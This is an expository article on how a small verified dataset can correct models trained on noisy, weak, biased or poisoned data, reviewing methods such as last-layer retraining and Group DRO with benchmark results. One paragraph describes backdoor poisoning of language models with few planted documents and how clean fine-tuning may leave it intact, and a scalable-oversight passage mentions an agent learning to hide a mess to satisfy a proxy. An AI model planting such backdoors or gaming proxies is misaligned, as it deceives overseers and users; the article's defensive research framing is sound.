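# How small a trusted dataset can be and still correct a model trained on untrusted data

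## Trusted data, untrusted data and what correction means

Suppose a retailer trains an image classifier on a million photographs of clothing. A program collected the photographs from online marketplaces and guessed each label from the seller's text, and nobody has checked the result. Some of the classifier's mistakes come from the labels. An expert at the retailer has time to check two hundred of the photographs. How much those two hundred checked photographs can help repair the model depends heavily on what went wrong in the full dataset.

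A public dataset called Clothing1M is close to this case. It contains a million clothing images with unreliable labels, and human annotations for 50,000. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) uses it to study the same problem. Trusted data, in that paper's sense, are examples treated as correct because someone has verified their labels or contents. Untrusted data are the rest, which may be biased, mislabelled, produced by a weaker labeller or partly planted by an adversary. Many untrusted examples are good, but nobody knows which. Correction means using the trusted data to change a model trained on untrusted data so that it behaves as if it had trained on good data.

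Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, asked whether a large untrusted dataset can reduce the amount of trusted data that learning requires. It can't if we assume nothing about the untrusted data, because they could be pure noise. The untrusted data can therefore make a small trusted set sufficient only if we know something about how they are bad.

### Four ways data can be bad

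A model can learn the wrong thing even when every label in its dataset is correct. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, most pictures labelled "butterfly" also show flowers, so a classifier can score well by looking for flowers. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites a more worrying case, in which networks for recognising pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differed from hospital to hospital. Flowers and metal tokens are spurious features here, meaning that they predict the label in the training data without determining it. A model that relies on a spurious feature does well on average but badly on certain groups. A group is all the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, such as butterflies without flowers.

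Wrong labels are the more obvious problem, such as a picture of a coat labeled "dress". Their effect depends on whether the errors are random or consistent. Hendrycks and colleagues corrupted the labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at strengths from zero to total. When they replaced labels with random ones, training without correction gave an error rate of about 13%, averaged over those strengths. When they instead changed each digit's label to one particular other digit, the average was about 50%. Random errors partly cancel out, whereas consistent errors form a pattern that the model learns. Almost all datasets contain some wrong labels. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) describes a search of the original MNIST and CIFAR-100 training sets, with no noise added, that found many images whose labels looked wrong or ambiguous.

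Weak labels come from a cheap source of limited accuracy, such as a keyword rule or a smaller model. They overlap with wrong labels (the retailer's million labels are arguably both), but their errors tend to follow the limits of the source, which repeatedly fails on the same sort of input. A model that trains on them long enough copies those failures. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports that a well-pretrained language model agreed more with the true labels than with the weak ones it was learning from early in training, but drifted towards the weak ones with further training. The accuracy of the labels is a poor predictor of how much they harm the model. Hendrycks and colleagues labelled CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, by drawing at random from the predictions of a half-trained classifier. This scattered the errors, and although only 40% of the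 labels were right, a network trained on them plus 1% of clean labels, with no correction, classified about 72% of test images correctly.

An adversary who plants examples often wants the model to behave normally except when an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. Ordinary inputs don't reveal this fault, called a backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean examples may not remove it, because the model already answers those correctly and training on them changes the model little. An attacker also doesn't need many examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents compromised language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters about equally, although the largest trained on over 20 times more clean data. If 250 of the retailer's million pictures were planted, an expert who checked two hundred at random would have about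 one chance in twenty of seeing one.

### Features and the final layer

Most of what follows needs only a rough picture of a neural network. The early layers turn an input $x$, say the pixels of a photograph, into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$ called features. Nobody chooses them by hand. Training finds features that help, and after training some of the numbers may carry information about wing shape and others about flowers. The final layer is linear. For each class $k$ it computes a score

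$$s_k = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k,$$

a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Standard training, which the papers call empirical risk minimisation or ERM, adjusts all the layers together to make the average loss over the training set as small as possible.

A fault can therefore lie in the features or in the weights that the final layer gives them, and which it is affects how large the trusted set must be. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, in which waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. One network was trained on data with no exceptions to that pattern. Its accuracy on the group where it did worst (worst-group accuracy) was 38.4%. When the same birds were shown against plain grey, the figure was 94%, nearly that of a network trained on grey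 backgrounds. The first network had learned to recognise the birds, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background. If only the weighting is wrong, a correction has to set a few thousand numbers in the final layer and can leave the millions in the layers below unchanged.

Fine-tuning is the more general tool. It continues training from the existing weights on a new and usually smaller dataset, and it may adjust every layer or only some. With two hundred examples and millions of weights, many different models fit the examples perfectly, so the result depends heavily on what the network had already learned. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) often found that a language model fine-tuned on a few dozen or a few hundred questions could then answer unrelated questions with some accuracy. They infer that pretraining had already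 encoded roughly the right answers and that fine-tuning caused the model to output them. Using existing knowledge in this way, rather than teaching something new, is called elicitation. It is the main reason to think a very small trusted set could be enough, because for most tasks two hundred examples cannot supply knowledge the model lacks.

### The baseline: trusted data used alone

The retailer could also throw away the million pictures and train only on the two hundred. If that model is as good as the corrected one, the untrusted data contributed nothing and the correction was pointless. Every correction method therefore has to produce a better model than training on the trusted data alone.

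Training on the trusted data alone is a strong baseline. Zhu and colleagues tested five ways of learning from eight weakly labelled English-language datasets against fine-tuning a pretrained language model on the clean examples those methods used for tuning. On most datasets, fine-tuning on the clean examples did better once there were more than about 10 per class. On OntoNotes, a harder task of finding names in text, it needed 400 clean sentences (only 0.3% of the size of the weakly labelled set) to overtake one of the best methods. Combining the two sources helped somewhat, and training on the weak labels first and the clean ones afterwards worked as well as more elaborate combinations. But with 50 clean examples per class (or 500 sentences), this gained less than 1% over the clean examples alone on six of the eight datasets.

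Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the earlier datasets were too easy. They looked for the crossover point, the number of clean labels at which training on those labels alone matches the better of two methods that use weak labels, either alone or followed by the clean ones. The crossover point was below 200 clean labels on four of six older text-classification datasets, but above 1,000 on two new and more realistic tasks. On a third such task, spotting unfair clauses in terms of service, all 200 available clean labels were not enough to reach the crossover point.

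Part of this disagreement comes from counting labels in total rather than per class. One of the two tasks with a crossover beyond 1,000 labels involves sorting banking queries into 77 classes, so 1,000 labels is only 13 per class, close to where Zhu and colleagues saw the baseline take over. But the other has 31 classes, which puts its crossover above 32 labels per class, and finding unfair clauses is hard for a different reason, because over 90% of the examples belong to a single class. Realistic tasks still seem to leave more room for untrusted data.

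A baseline trained on clean examples "alone" also relies on the pretrained model it starts from. The model Zhu and colleagues used had been pretrained on about 100 billion words, and they warn that clean examples might help much less in languages without such a model. *Snorkel DryBell* (2018), an industrial study, offers similar evidence, though its tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. It reports that classifiers needed roughly 12,000 hand labels on one task and 80,000 on another to match a classifier trained on weak labels.

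A baseline can also look weak because it wasn't trained carefully. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network on 3,000 trusted digits alone and got an error of 37.6%, which is surprisingly high for such an easy task. They trained for only ten passes over the data, which is fewer than a thousand updates for a set that small, so the network probably hadn't finished learning. Zhu and colleagues trained their baseline for 6,000 updates regardless of the dataset's size.

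### Counting the budget

The trusted-data budget is the number of verified examples available for all purposes. Papers state it as either a count or a fraction of the training set. Hendrycks and colleagues use the trusted fraction $t/(t+u)$, where $t$ and $u$ are the numbers of trusted and untrusted examples. The same fraction can require very different amounts of verification work.

| Dataset | Training examples | Trusted examples | Fraction | Trusted per class |
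|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 5% | about 300 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 50,000 | 2,500 | 5% | about 25 |
| SST film-review sentences (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 7,783 | about 390 | 5% | about 195 |
| OntoNotes sentences (Zhu and colleagues) | about 115,000 | 400 | 0.3% | several labels per sentence |

The retailer's two hundred trusted pictures are 0.02% of the million. If the crawler had stopped at ten thousand pictures, they would be 2%, but the expert would have done the same work. The number of trusted labels tracks the cost of labeling, and it is usually a better guide than the fraction to how much a model can learn from them. The fraction matters when a method mixes both kinds of data in one training run, because a few good examples can have too little influence. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues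 repeated the trusted images more often when training on Clothing1M, and found that it helped.

Neither number shows which examples the expert checked. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of clean examples whose true label matched the weak label. Performance fell substantially when more than about 70% matched, since examples that confirm what the model already learned don't correct it. Class balance can matter too. *SAGE* (2026) presents a method that uses a small verified set of clean and planted images to find other planted images in the training data. When the clean images covered the classes evenly, two known planted images were enough to find most of the others in several attacks. Without that balance, it took about five.

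Trusted data can be used for fitting, tuning and testing. Fitting changes the model's weights. Tuning chooses everything else, such as the learning rate, when to stop training, or which of several finished models to keep. Testing measures whether the correction worked. A paper that reports only the labels used for fitting can greatly understate how many trusted labels a method needs. Several of the methods that Zhu and colleagues examined appeared to need no clean labels, yet they relied on clean validation sets that in the standard benchmark often contained thousands of examples. Without any clean labels for tuning, none of the methods did noticeably better than the weak labels they started from. About 30 clean labels per class were generally enough to restore most of the benefit. Kirichenko and colleagues make a similar point about methods for handling spurious features, which tune on validation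 data rich in the rare groups even when they use no group labels in training. Mallen and Belrose count both training and validation labels towards the labelling cost, which is fairer.

The labels used for testing also have to be separate from those used for fitting and tuning. Choosing the version of a model that scores best on a set of examples is tuning on that set, so its score there will overstate how well it performs. The retailer may therefore end up with a hundred pictures for fitting and fifty each for tuning and testing. How much fifty pictures can establish is a separate question.

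### Limited access to the true objective

The clothing retailer could pay for more checking. The question becomes pressing where checking is slow or needs rare skill, which is how it entered AI safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced scalable oversight as the problem of ensuring safe behaviour with "limited access to the true objective function". Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The designers want a user who spent a few hours inspecting the result to be happy with it. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained only on that signal may learn to hide the mess.

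They proposed combining a few evaluations of the real objective with many evaluations of the proxy, which is easier to measure. In the version they discuss most, the agent learns from rewards by trial and error but sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, say 10%. The baseline is again to learn only from the attempts whose reward the agent sees, which they expected to be very slow. The few real evaluations are effectively trusted data, and those of the proxy are untrusted.

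The term has since widened. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) covers the difficulty of judging complex behaviour at all, as well as the cost of evaluating it frequently. Theoretical work often models what people want as a function that an AI can compute and people cannot. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that this work neglects how a model learns the right function. Mallen and Belrose return to the 2016 sense and treat oversight as a matter of cost. In their example, a model may know of security flaws in software, but reliable labels for subtly insecure code would be extremely expensive.

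Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed people who build and buy training tasks for frontier models. Each task consists of a prompt and a way of grading the answer. Most cost between $200 and $2,000, so two hundred would cost between $40,000 and $400,000. The interviewees named quality control as the main bottleneck. Establishing the correct answer is sometimes even more expensive, as in protein-structure prediction, where *Refereed Learning* (2025) points out that checking a model's answer can take a physical experiment.

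Even expensive expert labels can be uncertain. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts compared pieces of work from their own occupations without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. A trusted label for this kind of work is therefore a careful judgment that a second expert would often disagree with.

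## Retraining the last layer on a few hundred balanced examples

A small trusted set should be most useful when a network has already learned the right features and only its final layer weights them wrongly. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues introduced deep feature reweighting, a correction method based on that possibility. It replaces only the final layer, fitting a new one on a few hundred examples in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. Much of the later work on spurious features extends this method or uses it as a baseline.

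The trusted examples are useful in this case because every group is equally common among them, not because their labels are better. The labels in the untrusted data are already mostly correct. To assemble a balanced set, someone has to know both the label and the spurious feature of each example, such as the kind of bird and the kind of background.

### The four benchmarks

The task in Waterbirds is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the spurious feature. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The task there is to tell whether the person is blond, and gender is the spurious feature because very few of the men are. The group sizes below come from LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*. (Kirichenko and colleagues give the same numbers for Waterbirds but attach them to the wrong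 groups in one passage.)

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 466 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 133 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 |
| CelebA | non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 |
| CelebA | blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 |
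| CelebA | blond man | 1,387 | 182 |

In the Waterbirds training set, guessing the type of bird from the background is right 95% of the time. In CelebA, a network that called every man non-blond would misclassify 2% of the men and less than 1% of all photographs, so standard training does little to correct these errors.

The other two benchmarks consist of text. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Negation words such as "no" and "never" are the spurious feature, because 76% of the training pairs with a negation in the second sentence are contradictions. CivilComments contains online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. About 16% of the training comments that mention a gender, race, religion or similar identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others, so a model can learn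 to treat the mention as a sign of toxicity.

### The procedure

The network must not have seen the trusted examples during standard training. Kirichenko and colleagues took them from each benchmark's validation set.

1. Train the whole network on the untrusted data with standard training. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze the rest. Run the held-out examples through it, record the features $\phi(x)$ of each one, and rescale every feature to mean zero and standard deviation one.
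3. Keep all the held-out examples from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
4. Fit a new final layer on this balanced set, using logistic regression with an $\ell_1$ penalty.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

If we write the two classes as $y_i = \pm 1$, step 4 looks for the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

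$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\,(w\cdot\phi(x_i)+b)}\right)+\alpha\sum_{j}|w_j|.$$

The left-hand term is small when the classifier gives the correct class a high score on every example. The right-hand term penalizes every nonzero weight, which pushes many of the weights to exactly zero. The penalty's strength $\alpha$ is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues tried seven values, fitting the classifier on half of the validation set and comparing worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refitted it on the whole set with the best value.

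Each fit on Waterbirds uses 4 × 133 = 532 images, and each fit on CelebA uses 4 × 182 = 728. Both use ResNet-50, a standard image classifier whose final layer assigns weights to 2,048 features. That is almost four times the number of Waterbirds images, so many different weightings classify all 532 correctly, and some of those still rely on the background. The penalty narrows the choice. Without it, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging helps for a similar reason. A single fit on CelebA reached about 85%, and the average of three reached 88.6%.

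The figure of 532 understates how much trusted data the method uses, though. The ten random draws differ, so together they use nearly all of the 1,199 validation images on Waterbirds and almost 5,000 of the 19,867 on CelebA. Someone also has to find the rare examples. Blond men make up about 0.9% of CelebA, so a person checking photographs at random would go through about 20,000 to find 182. This work is less visible on Waterbirds because, as LaBonte and colleagues point out, its validation set has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds within each class. In a sample that resembled the training set, finding 133 waterbirds on land would take more than 11,000 images. Later methods such as SELF are therefore designed to use far fewer group labels.

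### What retraining gained

Kirichenko and colleagues report these accuracies before and after the retraining. The mean weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
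| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The mean fell by about 4 or 5 points on three of the datasets. Some loss is hard to avoid, since the background helps with the common groups and the new final layer uses it less. Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much the rare groups matter. On the two image datasets, the results roughly match those of Group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example.

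The gains on text were smaller even though the trusted sets were larger. The smallest group in the MultiNLI validation set has 613 pairs, so a balanced set across the six groups has 3,678, about seven times as many examples as the Waterbirds set. The number of trusted examples evidently wasn't the main thing that limited the gains on MultiNLI.

When LaBonte and colleagues re-ran the method, they got 92.4% on Waterbirds and 87.0% on CelebA. They changed several details, most notably replacing the tuned $\ell_1$ penalty with a fixed penalty on the squares of the weights. They also used only half of the validation set for fitting, which left about 66 waterbirds on land and 91 blond men. So neither the exact form of the penalty nor having all 133 or 182 of the rarest examples seems critical.

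### Evidence that the features were already there

The retraining could only have worked this well if the frozen features already distinguished the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues ran the grey-background test described earlier on a network trained on the ordinary Waterbirds data, where 5% of the images are exceptions. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on images with their backgrounds and 93.7% on the grey images. A network trained on balanced backgrounds scored 94.7% on the grey images, only one point more.

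They also reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious feature. The network then relied too much on the bird. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 77.4% on ordinary images to 93.1% on backgrounds with no bird. Networks therefore learn both features and use whatever predicts the label, rather than simply having a general bias toward backgrounds.

The scores suggest how the two are combined. For a given class, the score of a full image was close to a sum:

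$$s(\text{bird on background}) \approx s(\text{bird alone}) + s(\text{background alone}).$$

If the network computes the two parts almost separately and adds them at the end, a correction only has to shrink one of them, which is a much smaller task than teaching a network to recognise waterbirds.

All these networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned features of birds before they were trained on any untrusted data. To address this possibility, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from random weights on two artificial problems.

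In Dominoes, each image consists of two pictures stacked vertically. The top one is a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom one, which alone determines the label, is a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the version. The top digit matches the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. At 100%, the networks relied entirely on the easy top digit, and worst-group accuracy was 0%. But a new final layer, fitted to the same networks' features on balanced held-out images, still classified the bottom picture with high accuracy in the 7-or-9 and coat-or-dress versions. At 95% and 99%, it did so in all three versions, almost as well as a network trained only on the bottom pictures.

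Separating coats from dresses after training with a perfect match doesn't prove that the network had learned anything about clothes. A control network trained only on the top digits never saw a coat or a dress, yet it did about as well (92.1%) with a new final layer fitted in the same way. Features that separate 0 from 1 are apparently good enough to separate coats from dresses. The 7-or-9 version is better evidence (99% against 92.5% for the control), and so are the results with 95% and 99% matches, which beat the control in every version.

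The other problem, ColorMNIST, sorts handwritten digits into five classes and gives each class a colour that usually goes with it. When the colour matched the class in 95% of the training images, retraining the final layer raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on images with no link between colour and class. When the colour always matched, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%. These corrections used about 6,000 trusted digits, however, so they show that the network had learned the features needed to classify the digits, but don't show whether a few hundred examples would be enough to make use of them.

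Kirichenko and colleagues also removed the rare groups from the training data of the four benchmarks before standard training. The CelebA network, trained without any blond men, classified 21.7% of them correctly. The researchers then fitted a new final layer on a balanced set that included the held-back training examples. Worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0% on CelebA, from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds, and from 8.4% to 66.5% on CivilComments. Only 56 waterbirds on land were available, so each Waterbirds fit used 224 images, although tuning still used the validation set.

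The same experiment shows why the rare examples in the trusted set must be new to the network. When the network had already trained on the rare groups and the final layer was refitted on them, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 80.7%, even though each fit used 5,548 images. A fit on 728 images that the network had not seen reached 88.3%. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that a network's features for examples it trained on differ from its features for new examples of the same kind, so a final layer fitted to the old ones doesn't transfer well. The 89.0% above came from balanced sets of 5,548 images in which only the 1,387 blond men were new to the network, and it is barely higher than the result from 728 images. The networks behind these two results had trained on slightly different data, but the comparison still suggests that beyond a few hundred examples, the size of the trusted set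 matters much less than whether its rare examples are new to the network.

### Why the final layer prefers the background

None of this explains why the final layer leans on the background when the bird is the better guide. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, trace part of the preference to the penalty on large weights. Take a direction $k$ in feature space along which the examples vary with variance $\sigma_k^2$. To move the score by a typical amount $v_k$, the classifier needs a weight of $v_k/\sigma_k$ in that direction. A penalty on squared weights therefore costs

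$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\sigma_k^2},$$

which is low for directions with high variance. If backgrounds differ from one another more than birds do, as measured by the features, the background is the cheaper thing to use. Gradient descent without any explicit penalty has a similar tendency when the classes are separable.

Their remedy, whitening, rescales the features so that every direction has the same variance, and it needs no trusted data. It raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points for an ordinary final layer fitted to the biased Waterbirds training set, and it also improved deep feature reweighting on that dataset. But it gave deep feature reweighting no significant gain on CelebA or MultiNLI. Unlike a balanced trusted set, whitening relies on the spurious feature having high variance, which Holstege and colleagues suggest may not be true of the negation words in MultiNLI.

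### How much the untrusted data contributed

Kirichenko and colleagues report enough variations to compare the method with the baseline of using the trusted data alone.

| Starting point | Use of untrusted data | Use of trusted data | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet weights | trains all layers | fits final layer | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet weights | none | fine-tunes all layers | 89.3% | 84.4% |
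| ImageNet weights | none | fits final layer | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Random weights | trains all layers | fits final layer | 53.9% | 85.0% |

Fine-tuning a pretrained network on the trusted images alone gives 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. By that measure, the untrusted data added fewer than 4 points on either dataset. Most of the performance on Waterbirds came from the trusted set and the pretrained weights. On CelebA, however, frozen ImageNet features reached only 73.1%, presumably because hair colour is of little use for naming the objects in ImageNet, so the network had to adapt its features to faces using either the trusted or the untrusted images.

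A separate ablation varied how many layers were reset and retrained on the trusted set. Resetting the last two layers instead of one made no difference on Waterbirds and lowered worst-group accuracy by about a point on CelebA. Resetting the last block of layers reduced it to 90.7% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA. Resetting the whole network and training it on the balanced validation images gave 35.6% on Waterbirds, worse than guessing, and 77.8% on CelebA. The full reset erased the network's pretraining as well as what it had learned from the untrusted data, so the 35.6% reflects training a large network from scratch on a few hundred bird pictures and isn't evidence against fine-tuning every layer.

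### When the features are missing

The clearest failure on the standard benchmarks is the 53.9% in the table, for Waterbirds without pretraining. Its 4,795 training images were too few to teach the network good bird features, so the new final layer had little useful information to use. On CelebA, which has 162,770 training images, the result without pretraining was 85.0%. The untrusted dataset, or whatever the network trained on before it, has to be large enough to teach the features that retraining on the trusted set will later reweight.

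A network's worst-group accuracy before its last layer is retrained is a poor guide to how well retraining will work. On Waterbirds, one set of training settings produced a network with a worst-group accuracy of 24.1%, far below the usual 74.9%, but retraining the last layer still raised it to 88.0%.

A network may also fail to learn a feature because the spurious one makes it unnecessary. In the car-or-truck version of Dominoes, when the digit at the top always matches the vehicle class, the network can reach zero training error using only the digit, which is easier to learn than the vehicle. A new final layer on this network did about as well as one on the network trained without vehicle images, which scored 61.4% on a task where guessing gives 50%. When 1% of the training images were mismatched, the vehicle class could again be read from the features.

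More trusted data doesn't make up for weak features. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture more than by shape. On test images where the two conflict, ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its final layer on a version of ImageNet containing 1.2 million images with the original textures removed, and the share rose to 34.0%. A network trained on those images from the start reached 81.4%. Retraining the final layer used over a thousand times as many examples as on Waterbirds but closed less than a quarter of the gap.

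On real data, retraining the last layer may correct a model only partly. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group while leaving the model susceptible to the spurious feature. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) credit most of the benefit to group balance, but they also say the method works only if standard training has already learned the right features.

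### Newer and larger models

If pretraining supplies the features, better pretraining should help, and on Waterbirds it does. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *$A^2$*, used DINOv2, a family of networks that learn image features without labels, and froze the networks rather than adapting them to the Waterbirds training images. Their baseline is an ordinary final layer fitted to those biased images.

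| DINOv2 model size | Worst group, biased training images | Worst group, balanced trusted images |
|---|---|---|
| 21 million parameters | 72.7% | 90.4% |
| 86 million | 84.0% | 94.0% |
| 300 million | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| 1.1 billion | 92.8% | 96.4% |

The three larger models beat the original 92.9% without using the untrusted data. The trusted set also made less difference as the models grew, from almost 18 points for the smallest to under 4 for the largest. Waterbirds may have become too easy to show much more. Rammohan and colleagues note that the bird is usually in the middle of the picture. When they cropped each image to its centre and fitted an ordinary final layer to the largest model's features, worst-group accuracy was 94.9% without balancing.

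Harder benchmarks leave more room for improvement. On the hardest version of Spawrious, where the task is to name a dog's breed against misleading backgrounds, balancing raised the largest model from 52.4% to 73.9%. On a cat-or-dog task in which every training cat is indoors and every training dog outdoors, balancing gave 74.2%, slightly below the 76.8% of an ordinary final layer. Neither dataset came with a validation set, so Rammohan and colleagues balanced part of the training data. In the cat-or-dog task, that data had no outdoor cats or indoor dogs for the new final layer to learn from. A few hundred photographs of these exceptions might well have helped.

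## Doing without most group labels

Fitting a new final layer takes only a few hundred balanced examples, but someone has to find them first. If each group were as common as it is in the training sets, a person checking images at random would go through more than 11,000 to find the 133 waterbirds on land that deep feature reweighting used, and about 20,000 to find the 182 blond men it used. On Waterbirds, the search would take more than twice as much work as labelling the background of every training image.

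Existing class labels shorten the search. About 5% of pictures labelled "waterbird" show a land background, so a checker who looks only at those pictures finds 133 such examples after about 2,600 checks. Finding the landbirds on water takes another 2,700. On CelebA, where men are almost 6% of blond people, the search falls to about 3,200 photographs. Researchers have tried to reduce the number of checks further by predicting the missing group labels or by using a network's behaviour to find the rare examples.

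### Labelling every example

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) needs the most group labels, one for every training example. That means 4,795 on Waterbirds and 162,770 on CelebA. Standard training minimises the average loss, to which the 56 waterbirds on land contribute very little. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimised the loss of whichever group has the highest:

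$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $n_g$ for the number of training examples in group $g$, and $\ell$ for the loss on one example. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when the group's loss is high, and scales each example's update by the weight of its group.

Group DRO often did little on its own. A large network can fit every training example, and once the loss is close to zero in all groups, the objective has almost nothing left to improve. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to that point, worst-group accuracy was 76.9% on Waterbirds but only 41.1% on CelebA, where standard training reached the same figure. Group DRO worked well when they prevented a perfect fit by stopping early or by penalising large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times more than usual. After tuning, its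 worst-group accuracy was 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI.

Labelling every example's group doesn't add examples to the rare groups. With the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, while the gap for the largest group was 1.0 point. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size, so that training focused more on small groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

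### Predicting the missing group labels

In *Spread Spurious Attribute*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied how well a small number of group labels works when a network predicts the rest. Their method, SSA, trains a network to predict the spurious feature, such as the gender of the person in a CelebA photograph. It then applies this network to the whole training set and runs Group DRO on the predicted groups.

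The predictor has very few examples from rare groups to learn from. The smallest labelled set in the CelebA runs contained 993 photographs, 8 of them of blond men. SSA used half of the set to check the predictor, which left only 4 blond men for training. SSA also trains the predictor on unlabelled photographs, using the predictor's own confident guesses as labels. With the same confidence threshold for every group, those guesses covered almost 46,000 non-blond women but only 712 blond men. SSA therefore sets stricter thresholds for the common groups, which left between 500 and 720 photographs in each group. The predictor then got the gender of 75.7% of blond men right, up from 67.8%.

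Although the predictor put about a quarter of the blond men in the wrong group, the final classifier reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%. Group DRO with all the true labels got 88.5% in the same experiments. Group labels only determine how much each example counts during training, which may be why they don't have to be very accurate. With about 2,000 labelled photographs instead of 993, SSA reached 90.0%.

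On Waterbirds, SSA reached 88.9% with a predictor trained on 58 labelled images, including 6 from the worst group. The figure of 58 is misleadingly low, because that group, waterbirds on land, is over nine times as common in the validation set as in the training set. At the training set's rate, finding 6 would mean checking about 500 images. CelebA's validation set has roughly the same proportions as its training set, so 993 is a realistic count of the images to check there.

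### Learning from early mistakes

Just Train Twice (JTT), a method from 2021, uses no group labels to fit the network. It trains a network for a few passes over the data, collects the training examples it misclassifies, and then trains a second network with more weight on those examples. If networks learn to use the background first, their early mistakes should mostly be birds on the wrong background. JTT reached 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA.

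A model's mistakes early in training aren't always a reliable way to identify the rare groups. On CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell as standard training went on, which is the opposite of the assumption behind JTT.

### Balancing classes instead of groups

One way to improve balance with fewer labels is to give each class equal weight and ignore the groups within it. LaBonte and colleagues retrained the final layer on half of each validation set, with three kinds of balance.

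| What they balanced | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Groups | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

On average, class balancing achieved 94% of the worst-group accuracy of group balancing, compared with 76% for no balancing. But two of the four datasets provide little evidence about how well class balancing substitutes for group balancing. In the Waterbirds validation set, each class has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. MultiNLI's classes are already the same size, so class balancing changes nothing. On CivilComments, class balancing closed almost all of the gap between no balancing and group balancing, and on CelebA it closed about 70%. Part of the reason is that blond men are about 6% of blond people,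 so giving blond people half of the total weight raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 3%.

LaBonte and colleagues also varied the number of rare examples while keeping the total constant. Their balanced CelebA set had 92 photographs from each group. When they replaced all but 23 of the blond men with blond women, worst-group accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 88.7% for the balanced set and 44.1% for standard training.

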